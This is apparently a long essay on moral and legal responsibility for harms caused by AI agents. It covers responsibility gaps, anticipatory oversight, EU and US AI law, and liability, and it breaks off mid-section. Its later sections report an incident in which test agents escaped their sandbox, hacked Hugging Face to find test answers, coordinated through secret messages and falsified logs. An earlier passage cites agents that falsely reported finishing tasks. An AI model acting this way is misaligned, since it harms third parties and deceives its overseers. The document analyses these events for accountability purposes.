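An obvious reply to Matthias is that people choose to sell and use unpredictable machines, and can be blamed for that choice. He partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it matters more than he allows, because somebody has to release a learning machine before it can harm anyone.

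Other sceptics question whether a gap would be so bad. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic than Matthias and Sparrow. According to a critic, Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs accepts that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Daniel Tigard went further in the title of a 2021 article, "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap". Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, describe his alternative as a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

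The hospital case shows how far the reply about choice can go. Suppose the developer tests its agent only on a typical month's orders, ignores a pharmacist who warns that wholesalers close on public holidays, and releases the agent anyway. Over Easter the agent orders an important drug too late and patients suffer. The developer could not have predicted which drug would run out, but it could easily have learned that holidays would cause trouble, so its ignorance is no excuse. There is no responsibility gap here, because the developer is to blame for releasing the agent as it was.

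Now suppose the developer tests the agent on ten years of orders, including rare emergencies. It runs a trial on one ward, tells hospitals where the agent fails, and pays staff to watch for late deliveries. The hospitals keep a reserve of drugs, and shortages become rarer than when pharmacists ordered by hand. Then several faults coincide in a way that no reasonable test would have covered, the reserve runs out, and patients are harmed. The developer still chose to release the agent, but it doesn't deserve blame for the outcome, because the decision was a good one given everything anyone could have known.

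The reply therefore gives us grounds to blame someone only in the careless case. This is not a flaw, because no one is at fault in the careful case. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such accidents to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. They think society may accept these accidents if the technology reduces risk overall, the danger to each person is as small as possible, and failures are as rare as is technically feasible.

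Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI. The objection matters for cases between the two extremes. If the developer had tested the agent on two years of orders instead of ten, nobody could say with confidence whether the developer had been careless. But professions and regulators can write testing standards for AI, as they did for bridges, so this part of the problem need not be permanent.

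Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He has a point about the word, since "gap" suggests that something is missing that should be there. But on that reading, the careful developer's case is a blameless accident, not a gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, one about knowledge and the other about control.

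People may not accept that an accident was blameless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention John Danaher's warning that the wish to see someone punished can lead people to pick a scapegoat. In the hospital, that might be the pharmacist who happened to be on duty. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, a study by Noh found that the public routinely regards AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious, and spreads responsibility across the people and machines involved. These findings do not show whom it is fair to blame. Blaming the ordering agent would not give the patients an apology or an explanation from anyone who had made a decision about their care.

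### Setting an agent's rules in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give an account of what people owe before and after an AI agent acts. Their example is an agent that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each action, she might as well do the work herself. If she looked only at occasional summaries, she could miss something important. For instance, each refusal might be reasonable on its own, but over a week most might go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She regards supervising students as one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this.

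Baum and colleagues propose that she set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. A hospital pharmacist's agenda for the ordering agent might contain the following:

- Purposes: keep every ward supplied, and put critical drugs first.
- Limits: use only approved wholesalers and stay below a set sum per order.
- Considerations for cases the rules do not settle: a missed cancer treatment matters more than a discount.
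- Conditions for handing over to a person: call a pharmacist if a critical delivery is a day late.

The pharmacist would then inspect what the agent had done, look for patterns across many orders, and revise the agenda. She does not have to think of everything at the start, because she inspects the work partly to find what she cares about but forgot to write down.

The agenda is useless if the agent ignores it. Developers must therefore train the agent to respond to the agenda, and they must build limits into the software. Outside controls, such as alarms that stop the agent, provide further protection. The agenda must give reasons for its instructions, so that the agent can decide what to do when two of them conflict. A person with limited time must be able to read the records, and a revision must take effect soon enough to matter.

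On this account, someone who sets and maintains such an agenda fulfills a forward-looking responsibility. Baum and colleagues argue that people's roles give them duties to guard against harm, as a driver must guard against collisions. The agenda sets out what the person's role requires. When that person delegates work to an agent, they guard against harm by specifying, checking and revising the conditions under which it acts. Merely filling in the forms is not enough. If nobody can oversee the agent properly, the person has a duty to postpone using it.

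The claim that guarding against harm consists only of giving the agent good instructions seems too strong. A hospital should also keep a reserve of drugs to protect patients if the agent fails anyway. Baum and colleagues could reply that the reserve is another staff member's duty, since they accept that other people have duties of their own. But in a small hospital, the same pharmacist may be in charge of both the instructions and the reserve, and writing perfect instructions would not excuse letting the reserve run out.

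### Owing an answer without being at fault

After a harm, Baum and colleagues ask whether the person in charge set an adequate agenda and carried out adequate inspections, not whether she foresaw or controlled the particular action that caused it. She gave up that kind of control when she delegated the work. They hold that she owes an answer even if her agenda and inspections were adequate. They call this "strict moral answerability", strict because it does not depend on fault. One of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed the concept in 2024.

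Being answerable means that the people affected may demand reasons. A student who was repeatedly refused a meeting could ask the research leader why. The leader might justify the refusals by pointing to more urgent commitments, or admit that the agenda was flawed but say that she could not reasonably have known. She could also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is true, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse the harm. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

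The hardest thing to explain is why someone who did everything right should have to answer. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a danger they cannot foresee. Kiener replies that a person who had no chance to notice a particular danger at the time may have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against causing harm. The pharmacist could not foresee this shortage, but she could prepare for shortages, so it is fair to ask her how she prepared.

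This makes it easier to demand an explanation than it is under van de Poel's account, which requires a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing first. The looser condition suits complex technology better. In the careful version of the hospital case, the families know almost nothing about the agent's testing, so they may be unable to form a reasonable suspicion until someone explains it. Giving an explanation is also far less of a burden than being blamed or punished, which is a good reason to require it on weaker grounds.

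Baum and colleagues say that strictness closes the responsibility gap, but they mean the gap in accountability. Their account still leaves nobody to blame if everyone took proper care, and it leaves open who should pay compensation. If nobody can work out why the agent failed, the families will know whom to ask but may learn only what precautions people took.

Several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If the software failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider must answer for that, while the person who set the agenda must still answer to those affected. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility is like a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. On their view, neither the developer nor the hospital could use the other's failings as a reason to stay silent.

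But their account covers only a single person in charge of one or more agents. They explicitly leave aside groups of agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, and institutions in charge of agents. In the hospital case, the developer, the hospital and the regulator are all institutions. The account therefore applies directly to the pharmacist who sets the agenda, but further work would be needed to establish what the organisations around her owe.

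### Bad luck and oversight for show

Suppose two pharmacists write the same sensible agenda, and an extremely rare failure harms patients at only one of their hospitals. Only that pharmacist must face the families, although she did nothing worse than the other. Philosophers call this moral luck. Baum and colleagues admit that their account shifts this luck but does not remove it. The luck now lies in whether the agenda happened to cover the situations that arose, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well on one occasion.

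They reply that bad luck does not put anyone at fault. The unlucky pharmacist has to answer, but she can be excused for what she could not have anticipated. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck. This is a good reply as long as having to answer is kept separate from punishment. If the hospital's managers held every such inquiry against her, she would be punished for her bad luck.

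Another objection is that agendas and inspection records could give an illusion of control. A hospital might file an impressive document, and a busy pharmacist might sign the weekly inspection form without reading the orders. Baum and colleagues concede that they cannot prevent this, but they think their account helps people recognise it. A real agenda gives reasons instead of just listing boxes to tick, and a real inspection examines patterns across many actions. The person in charge remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is complete. The signs of a token agenda or inspection are useful only if someone outside the hospital can see the records.

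Baum and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that present systems cannot be overseen in this way. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported completing tasks that they had not. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, people should wait before using them.

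### A theorem about dividing responsibility

The Tibebu and Shemtaga paper, published in April 2026, presents a theorem that seems to leave less room for hope. It says that for some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility can satisfy four conditions:

- Nobody bears a share unless they helped to cause the outcome.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome as they could have foreseen it.
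- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor might correct a diagnostic model, which informs a treatment model, which advises the doctor. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each AI agent acts partly as its human supervisors would want and partly on private information. They also assume that the influences around the loop settle into a stable state, and that anyone who helps cause an outcome can at least partly foresee it.

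They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the extent to which it acts outside human approval by the extent to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisors', each expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop. The theorem's central step is that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can then total at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1 and some responsibility is left over.

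For a loop of three members, the threshold is two-thirds. If *a* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so nobody bears the remaining 10%. In an invented clinical example, the diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26, and the treatment model scores 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.18. The lower score is far below the threshold. An invented trading system scores 0.62, just below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, which behaved as the theorem predicts. They note that the simulation tests only whether their model is consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

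The argument depends mostly on the rule that caps each person's share of responsibility at the probability of harm they could foresee, and that rule is unreasonable. Suppose someone fires a rifle into a wood for fun, knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting a walker, and kills one. Under the rule, the shooter bears at most 5% of the responsibility. Nobody else helped cause the death, so the other 95% belongs to no one. The four conditions therefore conflict even for one reckless person with no AI involved. In practice, we blame the shooter fully, because 5% was far too high a risk to take for fun.

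The claim that responsibility can always be divided below the threshold has the same problem. If each of the three members in the clinical example could foresee only a 1% chance that a patient would die, their shares of responsibility could total at most 3%, however little autonomy the models had. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that the probabilities the members foresee add up to at least 100%, which is not true of most accidents.

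It is also doubtful that an agent's autonomy makes the results of its actions unforeseeable. The result can be easy to foresee even when the actions are unpredictable. If a ward has so little of a drug left that almost anything the ordering agent does will come too late, the pharmacist can be nearly certain of a shortage without knowing what the agent will order.

The requirement that shares add up to 100% treats responsibility as a pie to be divided, a view that Baum and colleagues reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention that courts sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that nobody can be held to account for what AI agents do. But the paper does contain useful advice for designers. Each party's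 contribution is easier to trace if an agent does not adapt to its human reviewers' reactions while they are still making the same decision.

### Lawful weapons and a more violent future

Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, thinks much of the debate about responsibility for military AI has become too narrow. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she objects that researchers and officials concentrate on designing systems that comply with the laws of war. She considers this work important but says that what is lawful is not always ethical. Calling a weapon "responsible AI" may discourage people from thinking about its wider effects. In her view, responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force must see the people they affect as human beings, not data points. In the essay's summary,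 she says we should ask whether what we are doing now is likely to "propel us into a more violent future".

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes a related distinction between traceability and accountability. A military might be able to trace every step by which a system selected a target without anyone having to justify the decision. Schwarz had already warned in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethical thinking was disappearing from warfare conducted at machine speed and could disappear from public life more broadly.

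The attack on Zaporizhzhia shows why her question matters. An inquiry could establish who launched the drones and whether they were allowed to treat fuel canisters as targets, without asking whether drones that need no operator will make such attacks cheaper and more frequent. If they do, many more civilians may die even if each army improves its legal reviews. No single commander can answer for that, so governments have to consider it when they decide which weapons to develop.

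Compliance with the law still deserves the attention it gets. Moffett can call the attack a probable war crime only because laws of war exist, and a prosecutor can apply them to a strike that has already happened. But nobody could be convicted of making the future more violent, so Schwarz's question should be asked earlier, while governments can still decide not to build a weapon. A lawyer's assurance that the weapon could be used legally does not answer that question.

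## Rules before release and liability after harm in AI law

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, so governments will have to deal with Schwarz's worry about weapons in some other way. For civilian AI, lawmakers have used both kinds of responsibility. Some laws require developers to assess and reduce dangers before release, and others decide who pays after harm. The main ones apply from these dates:

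| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Test for large-scale risks and reduce them | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Meet safety requirements before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Meet safety requirements before sale | 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report some incidents | 1 January 2026 |
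| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom a defective product injures | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### What the EU requires before release

Most of the AI Act's requirements fall on "high-risk" systems. Some count as high-risk because of their purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must:

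- identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them, and go on doing so while people use the system;
- check that the training data are suitable;
- document how the system works and make it keep a log of its operation;
- give buyers clear instructions and a practical way to oversee it;
- make it accurate, reliable and secure enough for its purpose.

The provider must then show that the system meets these requirements. For most sensitive uses, it may assess the system itself, but an outside body must check some products. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

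None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for sensitive uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It also exempts systems already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements, which gives it a reason to release the software early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

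The AI agent that orders hospital drugs might not be subject to any of these requirements. Stock control is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and according to the 2026 amendments, software meant only to make a service more efficient does not perform a safety function. Yet a fault in the agent could leave a ward without a drug. Lawmakers who regulate by category have to guess in advance which kinds of system will hurt people.

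The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All providers of these models must document them, with some relief for open-source models. The most capable models are subject to further rules, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

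### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers developers of "frontier" models, the largest ones, but its fuller duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), update it at least once a year. The framework must also cover the risk that a model the company uses internally could evade oversight. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before deploying it.

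Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public cannot see these summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed such assessments from the public disclosures while revising the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers largely write their own rules under this system, so a regulator may have to settle disputes by interpreting a company's wording, which it would not need to do if it had set the standard itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework promised. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to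 work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that this model lacked that ability.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline. In the form that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025, it requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline is useful only if the incident counts as reportable, which soon became a problem under California's law.

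### Who pays in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it has happened. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes strict liability if the injured person proves that a product was defective and caused the damage.

The new directive states that software, including AI, is a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts could not avoid liability for a passenger's injury by blaming what the lift had learned.

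Patients would struggle to find a fault in complex software on their own. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This presumption connects responsibility before and after harm, because a company that ignores the AI Act's requirements before release will find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

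The manufacturer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, though countries may abolish this defence. Nick O'Donovan set a similar limit on a political leader's responsibility.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. If a defect in the ordering agent caused a shortage that injured a patient, the patient could claim against the developer. The directive would not cover the hospital's cost of urgently replacing the drugs, or a job applicant's loss from being unfairly rejected by biased software.

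The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. Technology companies had opposed the directive, and some governments thought the new product liability rules were enough. The rejected job applicant must now rely on national law, which varies by country.

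### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the American laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that would have stopped them from trying. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and, without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

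Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help. It later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own test, which it disclosed on 21 July.

SB 53 already required OpenAI to publish and follow its framework, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it did not require OpenAI to get permission for the test, build the closed environment to any particular standard, or let an outsider inspect it. The EU's AI Act probably added little, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and one of the models had not been released.

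SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Broadly, the law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone, those that cause a catastrophe, and those in which a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way outside an evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

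Part of the gap arises because legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly analysis. So although SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, companies often don't have to report near misses, even though a report could do the most good at that point. The break-in caused limited damage, but it showed that hundreds of agents could leave a test and attack a third party.

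An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. It probably would have required a report of the incident, but it is less certain that it would have prevented it. An auditor might have found the weak point in OpenAI's test environment, or might have missed it, since nobody had yet discovered it.

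### What OpenAI had to explain

No law required a public account, so OpenAI decided how much to explain. It gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

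According to Mission Local, this investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. As a result, the report is mostly about the agents and contains very little about the people in charge of them. Under strict answerability, those people owed Hugging Face and its customers an explanation whether or not anyone was at fault, and an inquiry that leaves out their decisions cannot fully provide it.

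OpenAI published its own account on 26 August and said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. By then, it had also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request was narrow and would have developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

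OpenAI also halted one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. All these changes came before any court had ruled. They could reflect a sincere change of mind, fear of stricter laws or lawsuits, or concern for the company's reputation, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

### California's lawsuit

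California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

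The state bases its case on two older and broader parts of California law rather than on SB 53's reporting rule. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure tests and constant monitoring. The other covers public nuisances, which are conditions that interfere with rights shared by many people, such as factory pollution in a town's air. The alleged nuisance here is the danger that OpenAI's experiments pose to anyone with a computer on the internet.

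California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations is true.

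An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

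OpenAI is right that other companies have lost control of agents. Four days before California filed its suit, a group of nonprofits had sued five developers, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, under the same law on business practices. But if every laboratory knows about a problem, each of them can foresee it. Common practice does not always excuse a company either. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

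OpenAI could say, like the manufacturers Matthias describes, that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do. That is a good answer about the route the agents took, which included a flaw nobody knew of, but a poor one about the general danger. The company had a reason to switch off the filters, since a test with them on would have understated what the models could do, but switching them off made it more important to keep the models contained. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on how strong its precautions were and what its staff knew in May and June. METR and Redwood Research had agreed to leave those matters aside, but a court can order the company to produce evidence about them.

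The suit seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for such a company. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and, more importantly, a court order to stop the practices. Such an order would impose a duty on the company's future conduct because of what it had already done.

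None of this would necessarily compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. Even in Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive would probably not have helped, because the victim was a business and the agents were part of an internal experiment.

### Evidence from drugs, aircraft and reactors

These AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but older industries provide some evidence about rules before release. The sedative thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 babies worldwide around 1960. In the United States, a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. American authorities recorded 17 affected births, some after doctors handed out trial samples. The drug was the same everywhere, so the difference is good evidence that a rule before release can prevent a disaster.

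Such rules can also delay useful drugs. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked, and the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number introduced each year then fell from about 40 to 16. He mainly blamed the law, while other economists thought that research had also become less productive. Slow review can do considerable harm even when the standards are sound. In 1992 Congress let companies pay fees so that officials could review drugs faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved in the same period had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

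The evidence about liability is more mixed. Patients need safe vaccines, but they also need companies willing to make them, and in the 1980s the threat of lawsuits endangered the US supply of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents sued the manufacturers over injuries they attributed to the vaccine. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the number of suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault and is financed by a small tax on each dose.

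American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. The industry blamed lawsuits, though fuel prices and a large stock of used planes also reduced sales. Congress then barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once it passed this age. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. The result does not easily apply to Hugging Face, whose customers had no control over OpenAI's test.

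Other evidence suggests that liability does make people careful when they control the danger. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five American states that limited damages for medical mistakes, and found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common there than in comparable states. A developer running a test is in much the same position as a hospital, because it chooses the precautions and a stranger suffers if they fail.

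Nuclear power and commercial aviation got the best results when they combined several methods. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators formed an institute to inspect one another's plants. They already shared liability for a serious accident under a federal scheme, so each had a financial reason to care how the others behaved, as AI developers would under Trout's proposal for a joint insurer. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. American aviation authorities and airlines studied incidents together and agreed on precautions before the next crash. The authorities credit this work with most of an 83% fall in the risk of death on commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. Operators in both industries also faced strict government rules and were buying better equipment, so it is unclear from these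 figures how much each measure contributed.

The nuclear scheme also shows that liability can cover only a small part of the cost of the worst accidents. It can raise about $16 billion for victims, while Japan's government has put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion.

Regulators in all three industries also supervise experiments, a feature SB 53 lacked in July 2026. A company needs clearance to try a new drug on people, a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and a licence to run a research reactor, because a test can hurt people long before anyone sells the product. OpenAI's break-in was an accident of this sort, so the company's own request to cover models in training and evaluation is hard to oppose.

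### Rules that date, rules that favour the large

One objection to rules before release is that new technology makes them outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. SB 53 had been in force for barely half a year when OpenAI's agents did something the law had not provided for.

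Lawmakers can change rules as AI develops. SB 53 requires California to review the law every year. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI law to ban systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and those whose makers could reasonably foresee such images but failed to take adequate precautions. But the EU acted only after these systems had spread widely and hurt many people. Rules that stay relevant for longer are better. A duty to report whenever an AI system breaks into someone else's computers would still make sense whatever the next model can do, while a threshold based on computing power may become obsolete as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

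Another objection is that large companies can afford legal and paperwork costs that would ruin small ones. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, supports this worry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining the most.

Legislators have tried to avoid this in AI. SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the EU offers smaller firms simpler procedures and lower maximum fines. These exemptions address most of the objection, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A firm with few customers could still train a model that attacks other people's computers, and would be less able than OpenAI to pay for the damage. Lawmakers could instead exempt small firms from paperwork while holding every firm that runs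 dangerous tests to the same containment standard.

### Do lawsuits come too late?

California sued four months after the agents broke into Hugging Face and accessed its data. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's computers and patients had died, a later judgment could not have undone those deaths. After a catastrophe that left no working courts, nobody would be able to sue.

Defenders of liability reply that a lawsuit over a small accident can prevent a large one. California wants the court to make OpenAI change how it runs its tests before something worse escapes, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses rests on the same idea. The prospect of being sued can also make other laboratories careful now. That prospect did not make OpenAI careful enough to prevent the July attack, perhaps partly because nobody had yet sued an AI developer over anything like it.

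That reply depends on someone learning about the small accidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but OpenAI did not recognise its own agents for days, and the state says that most of the 80 incidents were never made public. A company that did not notice an agent entering its systems would not know it had a claim. Requiring developers to report every loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, would give victims and prosecutors that information in time to use it.

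## Is it responsible to build a technology one believes dangerous?

Lawmakers have mostly let AI companies decide whether to build systems that could cause a catastrophe. Some of the people building these systems think the danger is very large. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI pursue the aims people intend, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, pursue those aims (Fortune, 2026).

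People who believe this and keep building usually argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people had better lead.

### A "calculated bet"

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith admit that the company is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this "a calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better for developers focused on safety to lead than to leave the lead to others. Commercial success is part of the plan because it pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

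The idea is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the seven did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

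Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of the argument a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this means showing that careful practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He believes Anthropic can make AI less dangerous this way than it would be if the company did not exist.

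The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whether or not this company builds it.
2. The company is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
3. Being at or near the front gives it influence over rivals and governments.
4. By taking part, it does not speed up the race so much that the harm outweighs the good.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

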